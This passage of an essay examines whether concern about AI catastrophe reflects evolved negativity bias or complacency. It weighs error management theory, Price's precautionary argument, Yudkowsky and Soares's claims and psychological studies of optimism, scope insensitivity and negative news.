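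Nesse then estimated what share of all responses would be false alarms, assuming that the strengths of harmless and dangerous cues form two overlapping bell curves. If an attack does ten times as much harm as fleeing, and harmless and dangerous cues are equally common, a little over a third of all responses are false alarms. If an attack does a thousand times as much harm and only one cue in ten is dangerous, the share is 89%. Nesse says he could find no data on how much the two kinds of cue overlap in living things, so these numbers only illustrate the principle.

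When Nesse modeled better information by doubling the distance between the two curves, the share of false alarms in the last case fell from 89% to 65%. Misses rose from four to seven in every 10,000 dangers, because the optimal policy accepts slightly more risk to avoid many needless flights. An animal that missed no more dangers than before could still cut the share of false alarms to about 70%. So Nesse is right that better information can reduce false alarms without any loss of safety, which gives both sides of the AI dispute a reason to want more research on how AI systems behave.

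Silencing an alarm, or blocking any other defence, may do no harm many times in a row and still do harm on the one occasion when the defence is needed. Doctors can usually suppress a cough safely, but after surgery a suppressed cough can lead to pneumonia. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster.

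A list of failed prophecies can't by itself show whether people frighten too easily, because a well-set alarm and an oversensitive one would both produce many false alarms. James Lewis's list of predicted disasters that never came, and Pinker's story of the Y2K bug, are meant to show that people do, but they need further evidence. Judging the response to Y2K requires looking at the costs. If the hundred billion dollars of reprogramming was certain to prevent the trouble, and the chance of trouble without it was 1%, the money was well spent only if the trouble would have cost more than ten trillion dollars.

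Nesse himself doubts the value of one familiar precaution, the ban on parking beside fire hydrants in many American towns. The chance that firefighters will need a given hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000, and he suspects that the parking lost over decades is worth far more than the quicker access. He suggests that towns might be safer if they put meters beside the hydrants and gave the money to the fire department.

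### From lions to AI

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is by the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. In the terms used above, if *M* grows while *F* stays the same, the threshold falls towards zero. Price draws his principle from aviation, medicine and engineering, not evolution, so his argument doesn't depend on whether negativity bias evolved or even exists.

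Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". He argues that the editors lacked the expertise to be anywhere near certain enough to dismiss doomsday, though he doesn't claim it is likely. He borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending a real case home is so much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. In each setting, the heavier burden of proof falls on whoever risks the worse error, and Price thinks that with AI, this is the person who wants to set the danger aside.

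Price illustrates the point with the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to delay. Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at around one in 100. But Price picked this example knowing that the warning had come true, much as Pinker picked Y2K knowing that nothing had happened.

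Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard for AI. About 100,000 flights take off every day and perhaps three a year end in a serious accident, a rate of roughly one in ten million. He offers this as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The limit is hard to apply because aviation risk is naturally measured per flight, but it isn't clear whether the limit for AI should hold for each new model, each year or the whole future, which are very different demands.

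Taking a risk seriously is also different from acting to prevent it. Each response has its own *F*, so each has its own threshold. A journal that gives the extinction warnings a fair hearing loses very little if they turn out to be wrong, while a government that halts AI development for ten years might lose a great deal. Price's principle very strongly supports the fair hearing, which is mainly what he was asking *Nature* for. It supports the halt only at a higher probability of catastrophe, or with a good argument that little would be lost by halting.

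The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligent AI within five years. He adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and that this is enough to warrant urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open what form they should take. His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so the chance of catastrophe has to be smaller. For example, if superintelligent AI had a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.1%.

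One commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because existing language models aren't on the path to it. AI's progress since then has made that reply harder to defend. The commenter also argued that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. This objection is stronger, because a low threshold doesn't justify taking a precaution that doesn't work.

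International law has its own version of this principle, the precautionary principle, which states developed for threats whose existence scientists dispute. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) places AI among those threats. On this reading, scientific disagreement about extinction could in theory call for regulation, although opponents of regulation cite the same disagreement as a reason to wait.

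### What the argument leaves open

The smoke detector principle can justify a policy of responding to the risk of an AI catastrophe, but it is no reason to raise an estimate of that risk. A walker who jumps at a 2% chance of a snake should still think the object is almost certainly a stick.

The formula does show how much a biased estimate would matter. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, Hubinger's lower limit, responding is worthwhile if a miss would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If fear had doubled that estimate, the corrected figure would be 5%, and a miss would have to be more than nineteen times as bad. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than a needless precaution can therefore accept the correction and still favor responding. At a chance of one in ten million, though, a miss would have to be about ten million times as bad, so the size of the estimate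 matters a great deal.

People may take precautions without thinking much about probability. Salali, Uysal and Bevan (2021), in *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, surveyed 5,023 people in the UK and Turkey during the first wave of Covid-19. Those who were more anxious about the pandemic reported somewhat more precautions, such as staying at home and avoiding crowds, with correlations of about 0.2 in both countries. People's estimates of their own chance of catching the virus had almost no correlation with their precautions (0.05 in the UK and zero in Turkey). The survey can't show that anxiety caused the caution, because it measured precautions at the start of the epidemic and anxiety weeks later. People may also have estimated a low chance of infection because they were taking precautions.

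The argument also needs an estimate of how much harm each error would do. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes this point about a different question, whether people are too quick to see minds in machines. It argues that nobody can justify a default until they have specified and weighed the harms of both errors. Writers who treat one error as the only real risk are assuming that the other does almost no harm. "Better safe than sorry" is a good rule for smoke alarms because everyone knows roughly how much trouble a needless alarm causes, but nobody knows that for AI.

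The simple formula also assumes that responding removes the danger. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) gives a more general rule, to respond when the defence does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. If a treaty would prevent only half of the expected harm from AI, the danger has to be twice as probable to justify the treaty. Nesse adds that defences that come in degrees, such as fever, should increase only until the next increment does more harm than it prevents. Precautions against AI also come in degrees, and outside inspection of the companies could pass this test even if a complete halt fails it.

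The policy also gains little support from the possibility that natural selection favoured alarm. Selection minimised the harm that recurring dangers did to reproduction, and the bias it produced may not suit a new danger. It may also have shaped behaviour without biasing beliefs, and McKay and Efferson urge error management theorists to distinguish the two.

A further difficulty is that an AI catastrophe can happen only once, though if anything, a loss that nobody can recover from is a reason for a lower threshold for alarm. Over thousands of noises, the impala's rare escapes make up for all the wasted running. Humanity won't get thousands of tries, so a policy's average result doesn't predict what will happen to us. But facing a gamble only once seldom makes people bolder. A family with one house still insures it, usually paying more than the expected loss, because a fire would ruin them.

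The problem is more serious when *M* has no limit, because the threshold is then zero and any story of infinite harm, however silly, calls for a response. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money. One commenter on Chappell's post asked whether people should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since the stakes there are very large too. Another replied that near-term superintelligence, unlike the claims of religion, would break no known law of physics.

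In the Royal Society journal version of *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) concedes that the Pascal's mugging objection is reasonable but thinks it irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people quote are "very far from tiny". He accepts that these probabilities are imprecise and disputed, but says decision-makers have to work with experts' rough judgments because there is nothing better. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it makes the case for precaution depend on the same estimates that, according to Pinker, fear has inflated. If the experts are wrong by a factor of two or even ten, Price's argument still holds for cheap precautions. If their estimates reflect nothing but fear, the objection applies to AI after all.

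## The case that people are too complacent

Pinker thinks fear has inflated people's estimates of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for two decades, suspects that people underrate the risk of extinction, if only because humanity has never experienced it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he searched experimental psychology for errors that could distort how people judge such dangers. Some of these errors exaggerate danger, but he uses complacency biases, or tendencies to underrate danger, to explain why so few people do anything about threats to the species.

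One reason people may be too complacent is their habit of looking to others for cues. In an experiment by Latané and Darley, smoke entered a room where people were sitting. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% did. Yudkowsky thinks that when nobody seems worried about a danger, everyone may be waiting for someone else to look worried. The same habit can also spread alarm, as in the cascade that Lichtenberg described.

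### Disasters that people played down

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people have often minimised catastrophic risks, and give the *Titanic* and Chernobyl as examples. They write that when people in authority insist a disaster cannot happen, "human beings have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun".

Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme on the psychology of ethics, published a commentary on this argument. The programme takes no position on whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone, because well-qualified experts disagree, but it accepts the argument's psychological claims. Developers stand to gain money and glory, which makes it easier to set moral worries aside, and people who have already spent billions tend to carry on for too long. Developers also find it much easier to picture a rival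 company beating them than a machine taking over the world, because no such machine exists yet.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose the *Titanic* and Chernobyl knowing how they had ended, as Price did with *Challenger*. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes an experiment on this kind of hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge, which could cause a flood if it became blocked. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% thought the city negligent. Yudkowsky adds that to save *Challenger*, NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals.

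The book's examples therefore show that people sometimes play down real dangers, but not that they usually do. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree. In *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, on the book's website, they accept that some panics are groundless and that humanity doesn't always overreact or always underreact.

### Unrealistic optimism

Unrealistic optimism is the mistaken belief that one's own prospects are better than those of others who face the same risk. In an early survey, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 100 college students about 45 threats to health and life, and found an optimistic bias for 34 of the threats. The more optimistic students also worried less.

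In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that results like this can appear even if nobody is optimistic. Suppose that five students in every hundred will get a certain disease, and that every student knows whether they will get it. The average risk is 5%, so 95 students will correctly say that their risk is below average. On a scale from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), those 95 will answer −3 and the other five +3, for a mean of −2.7. A researcher would conclude that the group is too optimistic, although every student is right. Real students don't know whether they will get the disease, so the effect will be weaker, but it is strongest for rare harms, which are the ones that matter here.

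Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing people's beliefs with a separate measure of their own risk. In *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021) scored 492 people in one Texas county on their risk of severe COVID-19, using medical conditions and other characteristics. People with high scores accepted that an infection would probably be worse for them, but they rated their own chance of catching the virus lower than people with low scores rated theirs. The high scorers also reported less distress and more recent travel within Texas.

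This is better evidence of optimism than Weinstein's survey, but it isn't conclusive. The score measured how ill the virus would make someone, not how likely that person was to catch it, and frail people may meet fewer others. The pattern remained, however, after the researchers allowed for household size and exposure at work.

This bias applies less clearly to extinction. Smokers can believe that lung cancer happens to other smokers, but nobody can expect to survive an event that kills everyone. If unrealistic optimism affects beliefs about AI, it probably does so through people's confidence in their own projects, so it would mainly affect the judgment of the people building AI.

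### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Scope insensitivity is the failure to care much more about a harm when it is much larger. In the best-known experiment, which Yudkowsky describes, Desvousges and colleagues told people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much more tax they would pay for nets. The average answer was $80 in the group told that 2,000 birds died each year, $78 in the group told 20,000, and $88 in the group told 200,000.

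The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and respond to that picture, however many birds are at stake. Something similar happens with human lives. When Carson and Mitchell made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600 times as large, people were willing to pay only about four times as much to reduce it.

People who are insensitive to scope underrate the harm of missing an enormous threat, so they set their response threshold too high and demand too high a probability before they act. But the bird experiment doesn't show which group gave the wrong answer. If ten million households had each paid $80 to save 2,000 birds, they would have spent $400,000 per bird. People may therefore care too much about small disasters rather than too little about large ones. Either way, they will give large disasters too small a share of their attention.

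Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried to correct for scope insensitivity about extinction itself. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the other half. Thinking about the city first made people notice how much larger extinction is. But the two groups gave almost the same answers when they then weighed preventing extinction against issues such as healthcare and education.

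Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI executives of radical scope neglect in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another essay on the book's website. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and cheerfully added that this left a 75 to 90% chance that everything would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with structural engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years.

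They also cite anaesthetists, who got used to a needlessly high risk. By the 1950s, between one and ten in every 10,000 anaesthetics ended in death. The rate stayed at that level, over a hundred times today's, for more than two decades, apparently because anaesthetists thought it was already low. In the 1980s they adopted simple monitoring standards, and deaths fell sharply.

The comparison with anaesthetists is good, but few people would call Amodei's figure an underestimate. If he is complacent, it is in taking too few precautions, not in underestimating the risk. Scope insensitivity may not be the reason. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some developers expect a competitor to build the technology anyway, and people who think they can't change the outcome may carry on even if they fully grasp what is at stake.

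### Learning from a short run of luck

Rare events seldom turn up in a short run of experience, so people who learn about a danger by living with it may underrate it. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev, with two colleagues, tested this in 2004. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Only 28% did so among students who weren't told the odds but could try out both options as often as they liked before choosing.

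Most of these students had tried the options only about fifteen times in total. Someone who tries the risky option seven times has a 48% chance (0.9^7) of never seeing the large loss. Psychologists call the difference between the two groups the description–experience gap.

People who live on flood plains behave much like the second group. Yudkowsky reports that many refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied them in the 1960s, called them "prisoners of their experience", because they took the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. Dams can raise the average yearly damage from floods. They stop the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does far more damage.

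Past experience is bound to be reassuring about extinction, because an extinction would leave nobody to remember it. Most people have also used AI many times without harm, and Wiggins thinks this is why the danger doesn't worry them. He writes that the word "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI seems like something that makes daily life a little easier.

### How bad people think extinction would be

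The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He predicted that most people would see the greater difference between the first and second. Parfit saw it between the second and third, because survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British people the question, with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as the middle case. They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question and analysed the answers of those who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best.

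| Version of the question | Share who saw the greater difference between 80% and 100% |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| People become infertile instead of dying | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% |

In an American sample, the share rose from 19% with no prompt to 39% when people were reminded of the long-term consequences and 67% when they were told the future would be wonderful. Infertility made no clear difference. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the immediate death and suffering, and neglect the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them.

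Caring most about people who are already alive is not a mistake, as neglecting something relevant would be. Half of the British participants who read the reminder still saw the greater difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead, and they may simply disagree with Parfit. Their view doesn't justify complacency about AI, since a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would be appalling even if future generations counted for nothing. In a separate American sample, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% thought extinction would be bad, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6 on a seven-point scale. These results therefore matter mainly for how much more to spend on preventing extinction than on preventing a catastrophe that would leave survivors, such as a nuclear war.

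### Why selection could favour optimism

Error management theory is compatible with complacency, because it predicts optimism wherever a failed attempt does little harm. If missing a good opportunity is nineteen times as bad as a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 5%. Someone who attempts only what seems likely to succeed will therefore do better if they overestimate their chances.

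Haselton and Nettle conclude that natural selection should have made people paranoid about their surroundings but optimistic about themselves. They cite a review of more than 70 studies in nine countries, in which people tended to think that their own lives were getting better while life in their country was getting worse. In another study, people thought they were less likely than average to have a car accident as drivers, but not as passengers.

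By this reasoning, the people building AI are drivers and everyone else is a passenger. The theory would predict overconfidence inside AI companies and alarm outside them. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of the companies, but it doesn't fit Hubinger or Coxon, who raised the alarm after working on the technology.

Competition may strengthen the optimism. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled rivals who must decide whether to compete for a resource. Overconfident competitors lose some fights, but they also win prizes that more modest rivals leave unclaimed. Populations therefore tend to become overconfident as long as the prize is large enough compared with the harm from competing. Johnson and Fowler think the model covers business as well as war, and a race between companies to build superintelligent AI looks like a good example. But overconfidence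 is an advantage in the model only because the losses are tolerable, so a tendency that evolved in such contests could be disastrous in one where a single company's failure might kill everyone.

The theory explains optimism about health less well, because ignoring a real illness is usually worse than worrying about an imaginary one. Haselton and Nettle suggest that this optimism is really about people's own efforts to stay well. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson, whose objections Gassen and colleagues discuss, replies that optimism can also persuade people that they don't need to make any effort. One study found that smokers who were unrealistically optimistic about lung cancer were less likely to have a plan to quit.

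An evolutionary story alone therefore can't establish whether people worry too much or too little about AI. Writers can use the theory to predict alarm if they treat AI as a predator, or confidence if they treat it as an opportunity. To choose between these predictions, we would need to know how people's minds actually classify AI.

### Precaution as a correction for bias

If people reliably underrate some dangers, a rule could make up for it. Koplin, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle*, discuss such a rule, proposed by the legal scholar David Dana. He argues that people do too little about climate change because they give costs that are certain, such as higher energy bills, more weight than uncertain catastrophes, and because they care too little about harm in the distant future. A precautionary rule could correct both errors by giving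 the neglected harms more weight.

It is hard to know whether people give a catastrophe too little weight or too much, and by how much. A rule that doubles the weight would correct their judgment if they give it half its true weight, but if they already give it twice its true weight, the rule would take them to four times. Koplin and colleagues, writing about changes to the genes of human embryos, point out that people also tend to fear unfamiliar risks more than familiar ones and to prefer things as they are. With a new technology, a precautionary rule might entrench those biases instead of correcting for short-sightedness. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether the biases, taken together, incline people for or against gene editing.

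It isn't obvious what a bias toward the status quo would favour in the case of AI. It could make people prefer a world without superintelligent machines. But companies already release more capable models every few months, and people used to that may see a halt as the radical option.

Giving extra weight to a catastrophe also risks counting it twice, because the response threshold already includes the full harm of a miss. Someone who has estimated that harm fairly has no reason to add more weight to it. Dana's correction makes sense only if the people supplying the estimates are biased, and Price's case for precaution doesn't need that correction.

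### Familiar floods and vivid machines

The most serious objection to the case that people are too complacent is that much of the evidence comes from familiar hazards, and people may react quite differently to a new and vivid danger. People know of AI catastrophe only from films, essays and warnings, not from experience, so they are more like the students who read the odds, most of whom chose to avoid the rare large loss.

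Yudkowsky's own chapter contains evidence for this objection. When asked how many people die from various causes, people greatly overestimated the rare ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about sixteen times as many. Their errors correlated closely with how much two newspapers had reported each cause (0.85 and 0.89). In another experiment, students about to visit Bangkok offered an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while a different group offered $7.44 for insurance covering the whole trip. The first group seems to have offered more for much narrower cover because it could picture the plane clearly.

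Wiggins's comparison with nuclear power could also support the view that people fear AI too much. He thinks frightening associations have made people overrate the dangers of nuclear power, and AI has frightening associations of its own, such as *The Terminator*.

It is also unclear whether the public underestimates the probability of extinction. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. A panel of 80 specialists in such risks had given a median of 6%. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In an earlier study that asked when humanity would die out, only about 3% of people gave a date within a hundred years.

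The same Americans set a demanding standard for making extinction society's highest priority: its probability would have to be about 30%. They also wanted much more spent on prevention than they believed was being spent. In another of the surveys, people ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. If people are complacent, it is about what they would do about the danger rather than how likely they think it is.

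A danger can also be new and much reported without changing people's habits. Gassen and colleagues describe a survey in Hong Kong around the time of the 2005 bird flu outbreak, when only 36% of people agreed that buying live chickens was risky, and more than 78% of households kept buying them. The virus was new, but people were used to buying live chickens. AI may be similar, because people read in the news about the risk of extinction and still use chatbots for everyday tasks such as making dinner. Wiggins suspects that a long power cut or a serious data breach caused by AI would frighten people more than any probability could.

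## How strong negativity bias is and whether it evolved

The argument that bias explains away fear of AI assumes that people give threats more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have run many experiments comparing bad events with good ones, and most support something like this assumption. But the argument depends on how probable people think bad events are, which few of the experiments measured.

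### The reviews of 2001

Much of the case for a general negativity bias comes from two 2001 reviews. One of them, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001), argued that bad events have larger, more consistent or longer-lasting effects on people than good events of the same kind. In thought experiments, people were more distressed at losing a sum of money than happy at gaining the same sum. In a diary study, a bad day tended to lower people's well-being the next day, while a good day made no noticeable difference. Living close to someone raised the chance of becoming enemies more than it raised the chance of becoming friends.

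Baumeister and colleagues hoped to find areas of life in which good was consistently stronger than bad, and found none. They emailed a mailing list of social psychologists, received about 100 replies, and used those as a starting point rather than searching the literature systematically. Psychologists who answer such a request probably remember studies in which bad had the stronger effect better than studies that found little difference. Their review is good evidence that the pattern is widespread, but it doesn't combine the results into an average, so it is poor evidence of how strong the pattern is.

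It is also hard to find a good event and a bad event of the same size. In a 1978 study, people who had won a lottery about a year earlier were no happier than anyone else, while people paralysed in an accident were less happy. This difference may not show a negativity bias because, as Baumeister and colleagues admit, nobody can show that winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad. Psychologists often use sums of money partly because equal gains and losses avoid this problem.

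The other review, by Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, opens with a cockroach. If it touches a delicious meal, most people won't eat the meal, but no delicious food could make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. Rozin and Royzman divide the bias into four parts:

- Potency: a bad event has more effect than a good event of equal size, so losing $100 might feel as bad as winning $150 feels good.
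- Steeper gradients: a bad event grows worse as it approaches faster than a good event grows better.
- Dominance: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Someone for whom a $100 loss and a $150 win are equally strong would still feel bad after having both.
- Differentiation: people describe bad things with a richer vocabulary and think about them in more complex ways.

Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four. It could matter for a technology that might bring both cures and disaster, but it concerns how people feel about the combination, not how probable they think each outcome is. They also found only "minimal but provocative" evidence for steeper gradients, and noted that loss aversion, the best-known example of potency, doesn't always occur.

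### What the debunker needs

The two reviews group together effects on attention, memory, impressions of people and decisions. These effects influence someone's estimate of a danger in quite different ways.

Attention has the least direct connection with belief. A man who hears a strange noise at night may lie awake listening for it and still think it was almost certainly the boiler. People can also choose to avoid possible harm without misjudging the odds. Someone who turns down a coin toss for $100 usually knows that the chance of losing is one half, but would mind losing the money more than they would enjoy winning it.

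Memory is more relevant, because remembering bad events well could make people think such events are more likely, through availability bias. Impressions of people are beliefs of a sort, and one piece of bad information about a new acquaintance tends to outweigh one piece of good information. But there may be good reasons to judge character this way that don't apply to other dangers.

A debunker who claims that negativity bias has inflated estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe needs evidence that people think bad outcomes more probable than equally well-supported good ones. Even a well-documented error about the probability of dangers may not show this. For example, Yudkowsky's chapter describes people who thought that accidents killed as many people as disease. They were badly wrong, but negativity bias can't easily explain their mistake, because death from disease is bad too.

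### Bodies and headlines

*Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) reports the largest experiment on bodily reactions to news. The researchers showed BBC stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries on six continents. They measured attention and arousal by recording people's heart rate and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories than to positive ones.

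Reactions varied a great deal around the average. According to the British Psychological Society, many participants showed no change as a story became more negative, or reacted less. The effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries, but with an average of 68 participants per country, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect in the other eight. The variation between individuals is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the bias to explain away concern about AI, because even if most people react more to bad news, a particular worried researcher may not.

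In *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, a Dutch team (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment. They showed 97 people four of the original stories, about a fire that destroyed a Peruvian town, food shortages in Niger, zoo gorillas returning to the wild, and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. Negative news again raised skin conductance, but by less than half as much as in the original (0.019 against 0.042 in standardised units). The result was not statistically significant, though they point out that it doesn't differ significantly from the original result either. When they pooled both datasets, they still found a small effect, but about 94% of the observations came from the original experiment.

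The Dutch participants also rated how aroused they felt on a nine-point scale. The positive stories averaged 6.45 and the negative ones 4.76, the opposite of what Dubèl and colleagues had predicted. With only four stories, the difference may just reflect the appeal of a particular topic, such as gorillas. But it does show that whether bad news seems more arousing can depend on whether researchers ask people how they feel or measure their skin response.

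There is much more evidence on what people choose to read. Between 2013 and 2015 Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait, tested several headlines for each story by showing them to visitors at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 12,448 trials, out of 22,743 obtained, that compared differently worded headlines. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because the competing headlines were for the same story, the result can't be due to bad events being more interesting than good ones.

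The effect is real but small. The average click rate was 1.39%, so an extra negative word brought in about three more clicks for every 10,000 times people saw the headline. Robertson and colleagues had expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but those words slightly reduced clicks, while words associated with sadness increased them. The researchers suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public. Negative articles do seem to be shared more, judging by the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024).

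None of this research measured what people believed, but it suggests that attention could affect belief indirectly. If gloomy headlines attract more readers, editors have a reason to publish more of them, and readers who take the news as a fair sample of the world will overestimate how often things go wrong. A debunker could reasonably argue that concern about AI catastrophe comes from reading such news, but that argument would apply less to anyone who had studied the subject in other ways.

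### Believing warnings more than promises

In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) tested whether people more readily believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits. They call this tendency negatively biased credulity, and stress that it is distinct from paying attention to bad news or remembering it.

The researchers took ten facts and wrote two versions of each, one emphasising a hazard and the other a benefit. Similarly, a newspaper could report that 10% of patients suffer complications after an operation, or that 90% recover without any. Each participant saw only one version of each fact, mixed with unrelated statements, and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, 202 American volunteers gave the hazard versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In the second,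 with 977 volunteers, the averages were 4.59 and 4.16. The gap remained whichever statement the researchers left out.

Before Fessler and colleagues, the psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had obtained similar results in Germany with a wide range of topics, and research on technology had found that people more readily believe reports that a product is dangerous than reports that it is safe. The studies that compare two versions of a statement are the best evidence for the debunker's premise, because they measure belief and both versions report the same fact.

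This result still doesn't show that people overestimate hazards. They may have believed the hazard versions too much, the benefit versions too little, or both. Since Fessler and colleagues had started from facts, the higher ratings for hazards were, if anything, closer to the truth. People may also have learned to distrust promises because so many come from people trying to sell something. And a listener can reasonably interpret the two versions differently because, as Fessler and colleagues note, a speaker who mentions the 10% is giving a warning, while one who mentions the 90% is recommending something.

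The size of the gap matters too. If the seven points on the scale stand, very roughly, for evenly spaced probabilities from 0 to 100%, the averages in the first study become 62% for hazards and 56% for benefits, so the odds people gave to hazards were about a third higher. If bias raised the odds behind Hubinger's 10% estimate by the same proportion, the corrected figure would be a little under 8%. The scale wasn't designed for this calculation, and people might be much more credulous about extinction than about everyday hazards. But bias would have to multiply the odds by about 110 to turn an estimate of 0.1% into one of 10%, and no experiment of this kind has found an effect near that size.

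People also varied in how much more they believed statements about hazards than statements about benefits. In the second study, this gap averaged 0.43 points, with a standard deviation of 1.06. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants believed the benefits more than the hazards, though part of that spread would come from which statements each person read. Participants who saw the world as dangerous were slightly more credulous about hazards, but that outlook accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

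A small bias could have a large effect if it operates every time someone repeats a story. *'A fiction author can do anything, we're bound by the facts'* (2025) describes an experiment in which people passed stories along a chain. They recalled more from stories about negative events, and ambiguous events became negative as the stories were retold. To see what this retelling might produce over many years, Fessler and colleagues asked student assistants who didn't know the hypothesis to judge 220 popular urban legends. The assistants said that a legend described a hazard in 78% of their judgments and a benefit in 24%, and a legend could describe both. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62% and 42%.

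This pattern fits the theory, but as Fessler and colleagues acknowledge, it could reflect attention and memory rather than credulity. People may retell the story of a poisoned sweet because it is gripping, whether or not they believe it. Religion also offers a counterexample, since belief in heaven is considerably more common than belief in hell in most modern nations, according to Baumeister and colleagues.

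### Rare events and surprising news

Bad events may get more attention simply because they are rarer. Most people have many more pleasant conversations than unpleasant ones, so an insult stands out more than a compliment. In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so rarer events carry more. If a colleague is friendly on fifteen mornings out of sixteen, a friendly morning carries about 0.1 bits and an unfriendly one carries 4. Someone trying to understand the colleague would be right to think harder about the unfriendly morning.

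Bad behaviour can also be better evidence about a person than good behaviour. Suppose that dishonest people are ten times as likely as honest people to cheat a friend, but almost equally likely to help a neighbour move house. Cheating has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of dishonesty, while helping is almost no evidence either way. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to the cheating, and also to an unusually good act, such as donating a kidney to a stranger.

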